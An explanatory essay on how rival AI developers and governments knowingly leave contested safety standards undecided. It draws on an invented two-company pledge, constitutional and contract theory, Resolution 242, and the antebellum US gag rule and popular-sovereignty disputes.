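# How rival AI developers and states leave contested standards undecided

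## What does it mean to leave an AI standard undecided?

AI developers and the governments that oversee them disagree about how developers may build, test and release AI systems. A rule on one of these matters is a contested standard when the parties negotiating an agreement cannot settle it. They can still sign a text on the points they share and knowingly leave the disputed rule undecided, which is called deferral.

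Drafters of constitutions, treaties and contracts were leaving standards undecided long before AI, and most of the theory concerns their work. Applying that theory to AI companies takes some inference, because a voluntary pledge between rivals usually has no court or legislature to settle what the drafters left open.

### One dispute and four clauses

Suppose that two rival developers, Alder and Birch (both invented), are negotiating a joint safety pledge. They agree to report every serious incident involving their models to each other. They may want these reports for different reasons, which would make this part of the pledge what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, but the rule itself is settled. They disagree about outside evaluators, independent specialists who test a model before its public release. Alder thinks that an evaluator who finds a serious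 danger should be able to block the release. Birch will let evaluators test its models and will listen to their findings, but insists that the company make the final decision. Neither will change its position, but both still want the incident reports.

Their lawyers could write the evaluator clause in any of these ways:

1. "Release of a model is subject to review by an outside evaluator."
2. "Before releasing a model, a company shall give appropriate weight to an outside evaluator's findings."
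3. No clause at all. The pledge covers incident reports and does not mention evaluators.
4. "A joint committee shall decide by 1 March whether an outside evaluator may block a release. Until then each company decides on its own releases."

The next day Birch has a model ready, and an evaluator who has tested it objects. The objection is a forcing event, which means the parties now have to apply the undecided standard to a real case.

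Under clause 1, Birch releases the model and claims to have kept the pledge because a review took place. Alder replies that "subject to" makes release depend on a favourable review, so Birch has broken the pledge. Both readings are definite enough that the companies could apply either one without difficulty if they agreed on it. Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more definite readings, so that each side can claim its own.

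Clause 2 has a different defect, which is that it is vague. Even people acting in good faith could not say where "appropriate" weight begins. If Birch reads the report, holds a meeting, writes a memorandum and goes ahead with the release, Alder can complain that Birch gave the report too little weight but cannot say how much would have been enough. The clause still has some force, because nobody could defend throwing the report away unread as giving it appropriate weight.

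Under clause 3, the silent version, Birch releases and Alder has nothing in the pledge to cite. Alder can still criticise Birch in public, as it could before signing.

Clause 4 is a delegation clause, which names who will decide the point later, and here it also sets a date. Alder has no grievance if Birch releases, because the pledge expressly leaves releases to each company for now, but Alder is entitled to Birch's help in reaching a decision by 1 March. Constitutions use a similar device, the "by law" clause, which names a subject and leaves its content to future legislation. *Deciding not to decide* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2011) found that 579 of 981 national constitutions left at least one of the 120 matters it checked to ordinary law. It separates clauses that require the legislature to decide from clauses that only empower it to. The difference would matter to Alder because, if the lawyers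 wrote "may decide" instead of "shall decide", the committee could put off a decision forever without anyone breaking the pledge. That wording postpones deciding whether to have a rule as well as what the rule should be.

Birch releases its model under each of the four clauses. The clauses differ in whether Alder can call the release a breach and whether anyone has to revisit the question.

### "Territories" and "des territoires"

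Diplomats and lawyers have argued for more than half a century over a real clause that resembles the first of these. In June 1967 Israel fought its Arab neighbours and occupied Sinai, Gaza, the Old City of Jerusalem, the west bank of the Jordan and part of Syria. That November, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) called for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories", so a partial withdrawal would seem to satisfy it. The French version has "des territoires occupés". "Des" contracts "de" and "les", so the phrase literally means "from the occupied territories", which suggests all of them.

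The delegates heard these rival readings at the meeting. According to the UN Security Council's record, *Mideast situation* (1967), the Indian delegate said before the vote that his government took the draft to require withdrawal from all the territories, which he listed. India had co-sponsored a rival draft that made this explicit, but set it aside because of how it read the looser one. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, did not contradict him. He called the wording clear and said that only the resolution would be binding, and that each delegation had its own interpretation and spoke only for itself. The Council then adopted the text unanimously. After the vote, Abba Eban replied to India on Israel's behalf that the negotiators had discussed the missing adjectives and place names at length and had deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing anyone's bargaining position. The French delegate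 then said that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity.

Whether this counts as deferral depends on whether the parties knew they were leaving the point open. Eban had an obvious interest in saying that they knew. But Palquest, an online reference work on the Palestine question, reports that Caradon and others later wrote that "territories" was deliberately chosen over "the territories", and Caradon's remarks at the time fit that account better than his claim that the wording was clear. The delegates therefore seem to have known that they had not agreed on the extent of the withdrawal, although India and France never conceded that the text left it open.

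Legal scholars still disagree about whether Security Council Resolution 242 requires Israel to withdraw from all the territories. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts of Security Council Resolution 242* (1977), a note in an American law journal, concluded that an objective examination of the records does not reveal whether the Council intended a total withdrawal. In *Conceived in Law*, Lynk argues that the debates, read together with international law, make the duty to withdraw clear. He also argues that the loose wording has let Israel claim compliance while it went on occupying the land it most valued. A chapter published by JCFA, a Jerusalem research institute, maintains that the resolution does not call for withdrawal from all the territories.

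### Where "constructive ambiguity" comes from

Diplomats who approve of such drafting call it constructive ambiguity. Writers conventionally credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, but the evidence that he coined it is thin. *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), an article on Security Council resolutions about the use of force, describes the phrase only as "generally attributed" to him. The Nixon Foundation, in its account of an interview with James Sebenius, who co-wrote a book on Kissinger as a negotiator, uses the phrase as a heading for Kissinger's habit of crafting language to break an impasse. That is evidence that he practised the technique, but it does not show that he named it. The phrase was soon used for other people's work too. Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity* applied it to the Camp David accords of 1978, which Israel and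 Egypt concluded after Kissinger had left office, because each signatory could proclaim agreement while interpreting the words differently.

Calling the ambiguity "constructive" also assumes that it helps, which people dispute. *Still agreeing to disagree* defends deliberate ambiguity against scholars who regard it as a weakness of design. Syria's delegate made a similar criticism in 1967, when he told the Council that the mention of withdrawal was almost worthless without a time limit or any means of ensuring it.

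### Why silence is the hardest form to read

When a text is silent on a matter, readers have no wording to argue over, as they would with an ambiguous clause. Ginsburg and Dixon call silence in a constitution "inherently ambiguous". The drafters may have meant to leave the matter to later decision-makers, failed to anticipate it, had no view on who should decide it, or endorsed the unwritten norms already in force.

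The silent version of the pledge could reflect a deferral, an oversight or an acceptance of existing practice. A journalist who read it without knowing about the quarrel could not tell whether Alder and Birch had postponed the question of evaluators or had never thought of it. Even the two companies could later disagree. Alder could say that they had left the matter for another day, while Birch could say that companies had always decided on their own releases and that the two had accepted this by leaving it unchanged in the pledge. Only Alder's account describes a deferral, because nobody chooses an oversight and accepting existing practice is a kind of decision. Ginsburg and Dixon point out that vague wording can raise the same difficulty, since the drafters may be handing the question on or may simply have chosen not to address it.

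The passage of time does not necessarily reveal whether an omission was deliberate. Loughlin (2017), in *The Silences of Constitutions*, describes the 1707 Treaty of Union between England and Scotland. The treaty barred English courts from trying cases that arose in Scotland, but did not address whether a litigant could appeal from Scotland's Court of Session to the House of Lords, a very sensitive point. Two centuries later, in 1920, the historians Dicey and Rait asked whether the treaty's commissioners had left this open on purpose. They would say only that this was the most obvious explanation and "possibly the truest".

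The political scientist Michael Foley gives the fullest defence of leaving contested questions unanswered in *The Silence of Constitutions* (1989). He describes "abeyances", gaps in a written or unwritten constitution that political actors preserve because an explicit answer would start a fight. He argues that an abeyance is valuable because it is obscure, and that it serves to postpone a conflict continually. Loughlin reports that Foley compared Britain with the United States and concluded that a written text makes less difference than one might expect, since Americans also rely on customs and understandings to keep unsettled issues at bay, and are if anything better at it. Foley also examined abeyances in crisis, under the early Stuart kings and the American "imperial presidency".

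A delegation clause is meant to get a question answered, in Alder and Birch's case by a committee by 1 March, whereas an abeyance works for as long as nobody insists on an answer. An abeyance therefore depends on restraint, which Foley associates with an advanced constitutional culture practised at living with conflicting principles. Two young companies racing each other have had little time to acquire such habits. If Foley is right, silence between AI developers should be more fragile than silence within an old constitution, though this extrapolates from his argument, which was not about firms.

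When tacit restraint fails, people sometimes impose silence by rule. Loughlin's example is the "gag rule" that the US House of Representatives adopted in 1836, which barred action on any resolution about slavery because the controversy was keeping the House from its ordinary business. He also notes that a founding text can leave out too much, since a constitution that offers only neutral procedures may be unable to secure its own survival. He cites Weimar Germany as an example.

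### Four questions for any deferral

The labels help sort clauses, but a text can combine several forms, and two clauses of the same form can work very differently. It is more useful to ask what a deferral leaves undecided, who will decide it, by when, and what the default is, meaning what each party may do until then. The answers for the four versions of the pledge are as follows.

| Clause | What is undecided | Who will decide | By when | Default |
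|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Whether release needs a favourable review or only a review | Nobody named | No date | Each company acts on its own reading |
| Vague | How much weight the findings must carry | Nobody named | No date | A company may release after giving the findings some real consideration |
| Silent | Whether evaluators have any role under the pledge | Nobody named | No date | Whatever the companies did before |
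| Delegated | Whether an evaluator may block a release | Joint committee | 1 March | Each company decides on its own releases |

Resolution 242 does poorly on the same test. It left the extent of Israel's withdrawal undecided. The Council asked for a Special Representative to go to the region and promote agreement, but gave him no power to decide anything. It set no date for withdrawal and asked only for a progress report "as soon as possible". The default was the existing situation on the ground, which favored Israel because it held the land. Eban told the meeting that Israel would maintain the cease-fire arrangements until peace treaties replaced them. During the debate, the Syrian delegate read out press reports of new Israeli settlements on the occupied land. He also complained that the Palestinians, whose future was at stake, were not represented.

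Negotiators can easily overlook the default because it looks like an interim arrangement. If the second sentence of the pledge's delegated version instead read "Until then no company releases a model over an evaluator's objection," the open question, the committee and the date would stay the same. But Birch would now be the one pressing for an early meeting, and Alder could take its time.

### Which AI standards are contested

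Disagreement about standards for advanced AI begins with what they should cover. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, reports that it remains unclear what should be standardised, when, and by whom, which is close to the first three of the four questions. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about fairness in large language models, a comparatively mature case, and even there found no universal formula for a fair output. The interviewees thought the established international standards bodies had sound procedures and good reputations but struggled with value-laden issues and the speed of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi propose that those bodies handle well-established problems and leave the newest technical ones to more agile partners.

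Developers and governments mainly disagree about four kinds of rule. The first is the risk threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. The second is outside audits, where the parties, including Alder and Birch, disagree over who may test a model, with how much access, and whether the findings bind the company. The third is the conditions for stopping development, including who would declare that one had been met and whether one company should stop if its rivals do not. The fourth is the publication of model weights, the numerical parameters that allow anyone who holds them to run and modify a model. Leaving this rule undecided has an unusually lasting effect, because a developer that publishes weights in the meantime cannot call the copies back, so a later decision could govern future models but not that one.

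## Why would rivals sign words they read differently?

Alder and Birch could have refused to sign until they settled whether an evaluator may block a release. That would have prevented the quarrel over Birch's model, but it might also have left them with no pledge and no incident reports. Ginsburg and Dixon analyse the same choice for the drafters of constitutions. Settling a point now has decision costs, meaning the time and effort of negotiating it and the risk that the talks fail. It can also bring error costs, the losses from settling it wrongly. Deferring can reduce both. Whether AI rivals can do the same depends on how closely their situation resembles a constitutional assembly's.

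### Why settling a point is expensive

Rivals can struggle to reach agreement partly because each hides what it would accept. Birch might accept a veto that covered only the gravest dangers. If it admits this, Alder will ask for more, so Birch insists it will never accept any veto. Alder overstates its demands for the same reason. The talks can then fail even though both companies would have accepted a narrow veto.

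Either side may also hold out for better terms. Ginsburg and Dixon observe that history often leaves groups with little in common unable to separate, so each can block a constitution until the others concede. AI companies can leave a negotiation more easily, but an exchange of incident reports is of little use without the main rival, so a leading developer has some of the same power to block an agreement.

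Deadlines, like grievance and mistrust, make agreement even harder. The United Nations gave the drafters of East Timor's constitution 90 days. In Iraq, the United States pressed for the constitution to be finished by a fixed date, although the main factions had not agreed and Iraqi leaders wanted more time. Negotiators who had to finish an AI pledge before a summit would face similar but milder pressure.

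Kenya's 2010 constitution illustrates the danger of insisting that a text settle a disputed question. Neither the old constitution nor the first draft of the new one mentioned abortion. Members of parliament then inserted a strict ban, the expert drafting committee widened the exceptions, and churches campaigned for a "no" vote in the referendum. Many observers feared that the whole constitution would fail. It passed with 67 per cent of the vote, so the danger may have been smaller than it looked, though Ginsburg and Dixon think the margin would have been wider if the text had not mentioned abortion.

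### Why drafters get points wrong

Drafters who settle a standard now may get it wrong, mostly because they can't foresee the future. In the 1990s Taiwan's opposition, the Democratic Progressive Party, pushed for limits on the president's power because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and was constrained by the parliamentary controls it had demanded. A leading AI developer could make the same mistake if it fought for weak evaluators and a less careful rival then overtook it. Drafters also misjudge how one rule will interact with others, even when outside circumstances stay the same.

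Some rules carry little of this risk because agreeing on a rule matters more than choosing the best one. The format of Alder and Birch's incident reports is probably one of these. Either company's template would work if both used it, so they would gain nothing by waiting.

South Africa's constitutional drafters faced both disagreement over land and the risk of choosing a bad policy. In the negotiations over the 1994 constitution, the National Party wanted to protect existing property rights, while an important faction of the African National Congress considered redistribution fundamental to the transition. By 1996 there was also concern that a badly designed land programme would damage food security and export earnings. The 1996 constitution required the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures" to widen access to land, but left the content of those measures to parliament.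 The government later shifted its grants away from poor individuals and towards larger groups and black entrepreneurs, without having to amend the constitution. Many supporters of land reform criticised the shift. Deferral made the policy easier to change, which reduces the harm from mistakes only if the later decision is better than the one the drafters would have made.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the undisputed part of the pledge, chiefly the incident reports, is worth V = 10 to each company. If they insist on settling the evaluator question first, the talks collapse with probability s = 0.4. If they defer it, a forcing event occurs with probability q and harms each company by D = 20 through accusations, lost trust and abandoned cooperation. Waiting also lets them learn about evaluators, which is worth I to each. Assume a settled rule would prevent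 the forcing event and favour neither company on average.

A company that insists on a settlement gets 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, which is (1 − s)V = 6 on average. A company that defers gets V + I − qD. Deferral therefore pays when V + I − qD is greater than (1 − s)V, which simplifies to:

qD < sV + I

The left side is the expected loss from the later quarrel. On the right, sV is the expected loss from wrecking the talks, which is a decision cost, and I is the reduction in error costs from learning more before the companies decide. If they learn nothing by waiting (I = 0), deferral is better when q is below 0.2. If I = 2, it is better when q is below 0.3.

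| Probability of a forcing event (q) | Value of settling now | Value of deferring, I = 0 | Value of deferring, I = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The formula assumes that the quarrel disappears if the talks fail, because there is then no pledge to break. But if most of the 20 comes from an accident with the released model, the companies would suffer it even without a pledge. Insisting on a settlement is then worth only (1 − s)V − sqD, and deferral is the better choice up to q = 0.33 when I = 0, or 0.5 when I = 2.

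The assumption that the rule favours neither side matters even more. If both companies expect the settled rule to be worth 3 to Alder and −3 to Birch, and I = 0, Alder prefers deferral only when q is below 0.11, while Birch prefers it when q is as high as 0.29. Between those figures, the companies disagree about whether to defer, so they have to bargain over that as well.

D also includes only the signatories' own losses, so if the released model harms outsiders, the companies may find deferral worthwhile when the public would not.

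Ginsburg and Dixon consider the possibility that drafters leave hard questions to their successors because they want credit for producing a text. They think this does not fit most constitution-makers, who usually care about their country's long-term direction. It is more plausible for executives and ministers who sign a voluntary pledge in front of cameras. In the formula, publicity adds to V. If signing brings each company 5 in good publicity, V rises to 15 and the threshold for q rises from 0.2 to 0.3 when I = 0, although nothing about evaluators has changed.

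### What fast AI progress changes

Fast progress raises q most directly, because each new model gives an evaluator another chance to object. If each release has a 5 per cent chance of provoking a serious objection, four releases a year give a q of about 0.19, and deferring for a year is still narrowly worthwhile even if the companies learn nothing. With eight releases, q is about 0.34, and deferring is no longer worthwhile even if I = 2. More capable models probably raise D too, since a wrongly released model can do more damage and the companies have more to quarrel about.

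But fast progress can also raise I. A rule that the companies write today may rest on tests that will be obsolete in a year, so they gain more by waiting for better ones. Sunstein made a similar argument about courts in his book *One Case at a Time*, advising judges to rule narrowly on the internet while the facts were changing quickly and the consequences were hard to foresee. In a review of the book, *The Democracy-Forcing Constitution*, Devins (1999) found this advice hard to disagree with but objected that the Supreme Court should not put off basic questions forever.

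The Court can return to a question when the next case arrives, but Alder and Birch benefit from waiting only if they learn something before the objection comes and then reopen the clause. If AI changes so quickly that each year's lessons are out of date by the next, they may wait a long time without ever knowing enough to decide. In the case with eight releases, deferral is worthwhile only if *I* exceeds about 2.7.

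V and s could also rise. V rises if incidents become more serious and the reports more useful, and s rises if each company thinks the evaluator rule will decide who leads the industry. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for deferral in some ways and weakens it in others. My figures are invented, so they can't establish which effects are larger, but they do show that a clause that was reasonable at one pace of release can become a bad bargain at twice that pace.

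### Why a long future makes rivals bargain harder

The political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the prospect of dealing with each other for decades helps rivals keep an agreement but can make it harder for them to reach one.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states prefer different deals, though both would rather have either deal than none. They hold out, which hurts both, until one accepts the other's choice. In the second, they have to keep the deal. Each could gain by cheating until the other noticed, but their cooperation would then end for good. A state is more likely to comply if it cares about later years, if the other side would detect cheating quickly, if the immediate gain from cheating is small, and if it would lose a lot from a breakdown.

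Caring about later years has the opposite effect in the first phase. The better deal pays a little more every year for as long as it lasts, so the prize for holding out grows with the length of the relationship. Meanwhile a state that values next year almost as much as this one loses little by delay. If neither state gives in at once, the expected delay in Fearon's model is:

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

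Here x is what the first state gets each year from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gets from the other deal. The second state gets 1 − x and 1 − y. The first and second states lose c₁ and c₂ per year without a deal, and both discount the future at an annual rate r. With invented values of x = 0.7, y = 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, the expected delay is five years if r is 10 per cent, and rises to ten if r is 5 per cent, because the states then care more about the future.

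Unlike the states in Fearon's model, Alder and Birch can sign part of a deal. This makes deferral attractive to patient rivals, who can start exchanging incident reports while they go on arguing about evaluators. But once they have the reports, continued disagreement harms them less, so each is under less pressure to concede. If signing the undisputed part reduced c₁ and c₂ to zero, then by the same formula the expected delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would rise from five years to almost seven. Fearon did not analyse this case, but partial signing does seem likely to lengthen the delay.

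He also considers the case where the states expect cheating to undo either deal. They then have no reason to bargain seriously, and a state may as well hold out forever or give in at once with no intention of complying. Many AI pledges are voluntary, so a company might concede a strict-sounding evaluator clause because it expects nobody to enforce it. By the same logic, a company that spends months fighting over one word probably expects that word to constrain somebody.

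### Why companies with courts still use vague terms

Vague terms are common in contracts too, even between sophisticated companies that can sue each other. When one company agrees to buy another, a "material adverse change" clause lets the buyer walk away if the target's business changes materially for the worse before the sale closes. The parties negotiate these clauses heavily but still leave "material" undefined, although they could easily set a minimum revenue or share price.

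The usual explanation is that precise drafting costs money now, while a vague term costs money later and only if a dispute reaches court. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, use this trade-off to justify why commercial contracts often contain vague terms. The trade-off resembles decision costs in constitution-making, except that contracting parties know a judge will eventually supply an answer if they cannot.

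Drafting costs do not fully explain vague terms, because a revenue threshold is cheap to write. Choi and Triantis (2010) argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that the expense of litigating a vague clause can be useful. A fall in the share price is easy to verify but is only a rough guide to whether the business has deteriorated. A proper court investigation costs more, and the expense discourages sellers with bad cases from suing.

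In another invented example, a buyer walks away and the seller would gain 10 by winning in court. A seller whose business is sound has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and one whose business has collapsed has a 20 per cent chance. If a lawsuit costs 3, only the sound seller sues, because it expects to win 8 while the failing one expects to win 2. If a lawsuit costs 1, both sue, and if it costs 9, neither does. Litigation therefore separates the sellers only when its cost is neither too low nor too high relative to the stakes. Choi and Triantis point out that the parties can adjust this ratio, for instance by fixing damages in advance or choosing arbitration. They show that vagueness can help in this way, but don't claim that it beats every alternative.

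Part of the argument applies to AI. A clause that blocked any model scoring above 60 per cent on a named hacking test would be easy to check, but a company could train its model to score 59. A clause that blocked models posing "severe danger" would be harder to evade because an evaluator could look beyond the score. But the screening effect needs a tribunal whose judgments are at least roughly accurate, and a voluntary pledge usually has no tribunal. Alder risks little by accusing Birch in public, even unfairly, because newspaper readers cannot inspect Birch's model. Without a tribunal, vagueness may still save the companies drafting work, but it does much less to discourage bad claims or reward good ones.

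### What a precise proposal gives away

A company may also avoid precise wording because of what the other side would infer from it. Suppose Birch proposes that evaluators may block a release for any danger except the ability to break into computer networks. Alder will wonder whether Birch's next model has that ability. Birch could have many innocent reasons for the exception, but a company without such a model would be less likely to spend time negotiating for it.

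Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signalling*, models this problem with a principal, the party who hires someone to act for it, who knows something that the agent does not. Leaving a term out of the contract can signal what kind of principal is offering it. Spier proves that, when drafting or enforcing terms is costly, private information makes contracts less complete than they would be if both parties knew everything. Intuitively, a confident principal does not pay for a clause about trouble that it thinks unlikely, and a worried one may leave the clause out to look confident. Alder and Birch are rivals, not principal and agent, so her proof does not strictly cover them, but what Alder infers from Birch's exception does not depend on who works for whom.

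Practising lawyers get much the same advice. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) tells drafters to choose a vague term if a precise one would reveal important confidential information or send a bad signal. The first question in the tree is whether vagueness would give the drafter's own side a material strategic advantage, which is also a reason to choose it.

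This makes the earlier calculation less reassuring, because it assumed that both companies knew q. Suppose Alder puts the chance of a forcing event at 0.15, while Birch knows from internal tests that its next model is likely to alarm evaluators and that the true figure is 0.5. With I = 0, Alder values deferral at 7, more than the 6 it would expect from insisting on a settlement, so it signs. At the true figure, deferral is worth zero to Alder. Birch can still gain from deferral if the quarrel harms it less, perhaps because it already has a product on sale. If Birch's D is 5, deferral is worth 7.5 to it. Agreement on a vague clause therefore does not prove that both sides judged it a good bargain on the same facts.

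### Agreement without shared reasons

All these explanations treat disagreement as an obstacle that the parties work around, but Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) is more positive about it. The paper describes participants in legal disputes who agree on a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein regards this kind of agreement as a source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

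People can also agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law, while disagreeing about what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes these agreements from agreements on particular practices. Both kinds help people with deep disagreements live under one constitution, but only the abstract kind leaves a contested standard undecided. Alder and Birch's promise to report incidents is of the particular kind, because both know what they have to send. If they instead promised to "release models responsibly", their agreement would be abstract, and they would still disagree about evaluators.

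Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They were concerned about a divide between researchers who focus on harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. They argued that the two groups could set aside their theoretical differences and press for the same policies when those differences looked intractable and the practical problem was urgent. For example, both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse. One group would be worried about criminals exploiting vulnerable people now, and the other about what might follow from developing advanced AI openly.

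The proposal assumes that policymakers listen more to a united community than to scattered groups. It contrasts the public feud over nanotechnology in the early 2000s with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists and lawyers set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. These examples make the benefit of unity plausible, but many other factors could explain each outcome.

The argument is weaker for commercial rivals. Both groups of researchers want AI to benefit society, and if a government adopts a policy they both support, neither group is worse off because the other got what it wanted. Alder and Birch, by contrast, are asking each other to accept limits. Each would gain customers by releasing its models while the other delayed, so they would face Fearon's enforcement problem even if they fully agreed on a rule. They also disagree about the rule itself, whereas Stix and Maas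 were looking for policies that both groups could support for different reasons.

Stix and Maas's closest example to military rivalry is the campaign against anti-ballistic missiles. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of technical and social scientists came to oppose these systems, built links with policymakers and with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Military rivals can evidently cooperate in this way, but Stix and Maas attribute the scientists' influence partly to their strong consensus on concrete policy goals. The case therefore supports agreeing on particulars for different reasons, but not signing a formula that each side reads its own way.

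Stix and Maas themselves warn against such formulas. An agreement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" might produce no policy and make it harder for people to discuss their differences openly. They call this the worst of both worlds and recommend tying agreements to specific actions. They also concede that even a well-drafted agreement may be brittle, because people who have never examined their differences cannot tell which new question will divide them.

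## How did earlier deferrals between rivals end?

Alder and Birch can learn from history how quarrels over deferred questions start, but not how likely a later one is or how much it would harm them. American politicians put off the question of slavery, but their deferrals broke down before the Civil War. The United States and China put off the status of Taiwan, and that deferral has lasted more than fifty years. The parties in Northern Ireland put off a dispute about the IRA's weapons, and that deferral ended in 2005, when the IRA finished disarming.

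### The gag rule

In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society began petitioning Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia. It chose the District because the Constitution explicitly gives Congress the power to legislate there. The petitions were awkward for the Democratic Party, which depended on both northern and southern votes. James Henry Hammond of South Carolina wanted the House of Representatives to refuse to receive them. Martin Van Buren, soon to be president, promoted a milder compromise (Jenkins and Stewart 2003, *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*). On 26 May 1836 the House resolved, by 117 votes to 68, that all papers about slavery would "be laid upon the table" without printing, referral or further action. The preamble, reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *The Gag Rules (1835-1840)*, gave the aim as "restoring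 tranquility to the public mind".

Tabling the petitions formally meant putting them aside for later, but *The Antebellum Origins of the Modern Constitution* (2020) points out that the rule's supporters openly intended never to return to them. John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts in the House, read the rule as a decision against his constituents. He called it a direct violation of the Constitution, the rules of the House and their rights. The rule named nobody to decide the question of slavery in the District and set no deadline. Slavery continued there by default, so slaveholders got the outcome they wanted for as long as the House left the question undecided.

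The best-known defence of such silences, *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* (Holmes, 1988), takes its name from the rule. Holmes argues that people who keep quiet about a divisive subject can cooperate in ways they otherwise could not. He observes that old friends in Cambridge, Massachusetts, avoid the subject of Israel to stay friends. Groups also have limited time, and one explosive issue can use up all of it. But he does not think silence always works, and slavery is his main American example of its failure. He also warns that gag rules are seldom neutral, because taking a question off the agenda tends to protect the existing arrangement.

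The House rule was also weak in practice because its opponents could challenge it easily and often. The first version expired at the end of the session, so the House had to vote on it again in January 1837 and in later sessions. Between votes, Adams would ask the Speaker whether a particular petition fell under the rule, and the House would end up discussing slavery anyway. In February 1837 he did this with a petition supposedly from slaves, and Southern members tried to censure him but failed.

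Supporters responded by making the rule stricter. In 1838 Charles Atherton, a Democrat from New Hampshire, combined it with a declaration that Congress had no constitutional power to abolish slavery in the District or the territories. The House adopted this, and so stopped postponing the question and answered it in the South's favour. In January 1840 it adopted a standing rule against receiving such petitions at all, which was close to what Hammond had originally wanted. The standing rule passed by only 114 to 108, and Jenkins and Stewart attribute a loss of about 20 votes to its harsher terms. Support among northern Democrats had fallen from 82 per cent in 1836 to 51 per cent.

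The House repealed the gag rule on 3 December 1844, by 108 to 80. DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution* credits Adams with successfully arguing that it violated the right to petition. Judging by the votes, he persuaded few of the rule's existing supporters. Northern Democrats who had sat in the previous Congress still voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule, while newly arrived Northern Democrats voted 51 to 21 to repeal it. On average the newcomers had more antislavery chapters in their districts, and 56 per cent of them had faced a candidate from the abolitionist Liberty Party. The deferral therefore ended mainly because elections replaced the people who had agreed to it.

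The House gag rule on antislavery petitions may have helped create the pressure that ended it. Most white northerners cared little about enslaved people, but abolitionists could now argue that slavery was depriving white northerners of their own rights. The Anti-Slavery Society grew from about 400 chapters in 1835 to more than 2,000 in 1840. It was already growing quickly before the rule, so these figures can't show how much of the growth the rule caused.

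### Popular sovereignty

The war with Mexico then gave the United States a large area of western land, and Congress had to decide whether to allow slavery there. From 1847 moderate northern Democrats, including Lewis Cass of Michigan, proposed leaving the decision to the settlers of each territory, which they called popular sovereignty. Childers (2013), in *Popular Sovereignty*, explains that the doctrine appealed to both North and South partly because each understood it differently.

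The disagreement was about when settlers could ban slavery. Cass and Stephen Douglas, a Democratic senator from Illinois, came to argue that a territorial legislature could do so at any time. Southerners insisted that settlers had to wait until they drafted a state constitution and applied to join the Union. The timing could determine whether the territory allowed slavery. An early ban would keep slaveholders out, leaving few of them to vote on the constitution. If the settlers had to wait, slaveholders could move in first and vote.

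Cass's original proposal left the timing unclear, and so did the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854, which organised the two territories. The Act, as excerpted on House Divided, a Dickinson College website, left the people "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way". Northern Democrats could rely on those words. But the Act also made that freedom "subject only to the Constitution", which southerners believed protected slave property in the territories. vLex's *Kansas-Nebraska Act 10 Stat 277 (1854)* describes this condition as a vague suggestion that the Constitution might somehow limit a territorial legislature's power to exclude slaves.

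Congress was much clearer about which rule would apply in the meantime. The Missouri Compromise of 1820 had banned slavery in this region, but Douglas needed southern votes to organise the territories and agreed to repeal the ban. Slaveholders could now bring slaves to Kansas until someone with authority stopped them. Northern anger at the repeal helped to create the Republican Party.

The Kansas-Nebraska Act let "the people" of each territory decide on slavery without making clear who they were. Etcheson (2004), in *The Great Principle of Self-Government*, shows the trouble this caused. Many Missourians had claimed land in Kansas but spent the winter at home, and some New Englanders arrived just before the election of March 1855 and went straight to the polls. The governor proclaimed that voters had to live in the territory, but many people on the frontier thought an intention to settle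 was enough. A census before the election counted 2,905 voters, yet more than 6,000 people voted, and a congressional investigation later found almost 5,000 of the votes fraudulent. Armed Missourians crossed the border to vote for proslavery candidates and frightened some opponents away. Both sides had good reason to send settlers, because whoever controlled the first legislature might decide whether to allow slavery. The struggle became so violent that it became known as "Bleeding Kansas".

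Politicians had been suggesting since 1848 that the courts should settle the meaning of popular sovereignty. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not exclude slavery from any territory. Chief Justice Roger Taney added that Congress could not give a territorial legislature a power that Congress itself lacked. This was essentially the southern reading of popular sovereignty, and Childers reports that northerners denounced the ruling and refused to accept it. The ruling did not end the dispute because by then northerners no longer trusted the Court.

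Douglas tried to preserve some of the old ambiguity. During his 1858 Senate campaign, his Republican opponent, Abraham Lincoln, asked how settlers could still keep slavery out of a territory after *Dred Scott*. Douglas answered that slavery could not survive without local laws to protect it, and that a legislature could decline to pass them. Terrill (2023) argues that the ambiguities of popular sovereignty let Douglas develop it differently against different threats. That flexibility had limits once southerners had a Supreme Court ruling on their side, and many of them thought his answer cheated them out of its benefits. In his essay *Popular Sovereignty in the Territories*, Douglas was still explaining the rival readings of the Constitution and quoting the Act to support his own.

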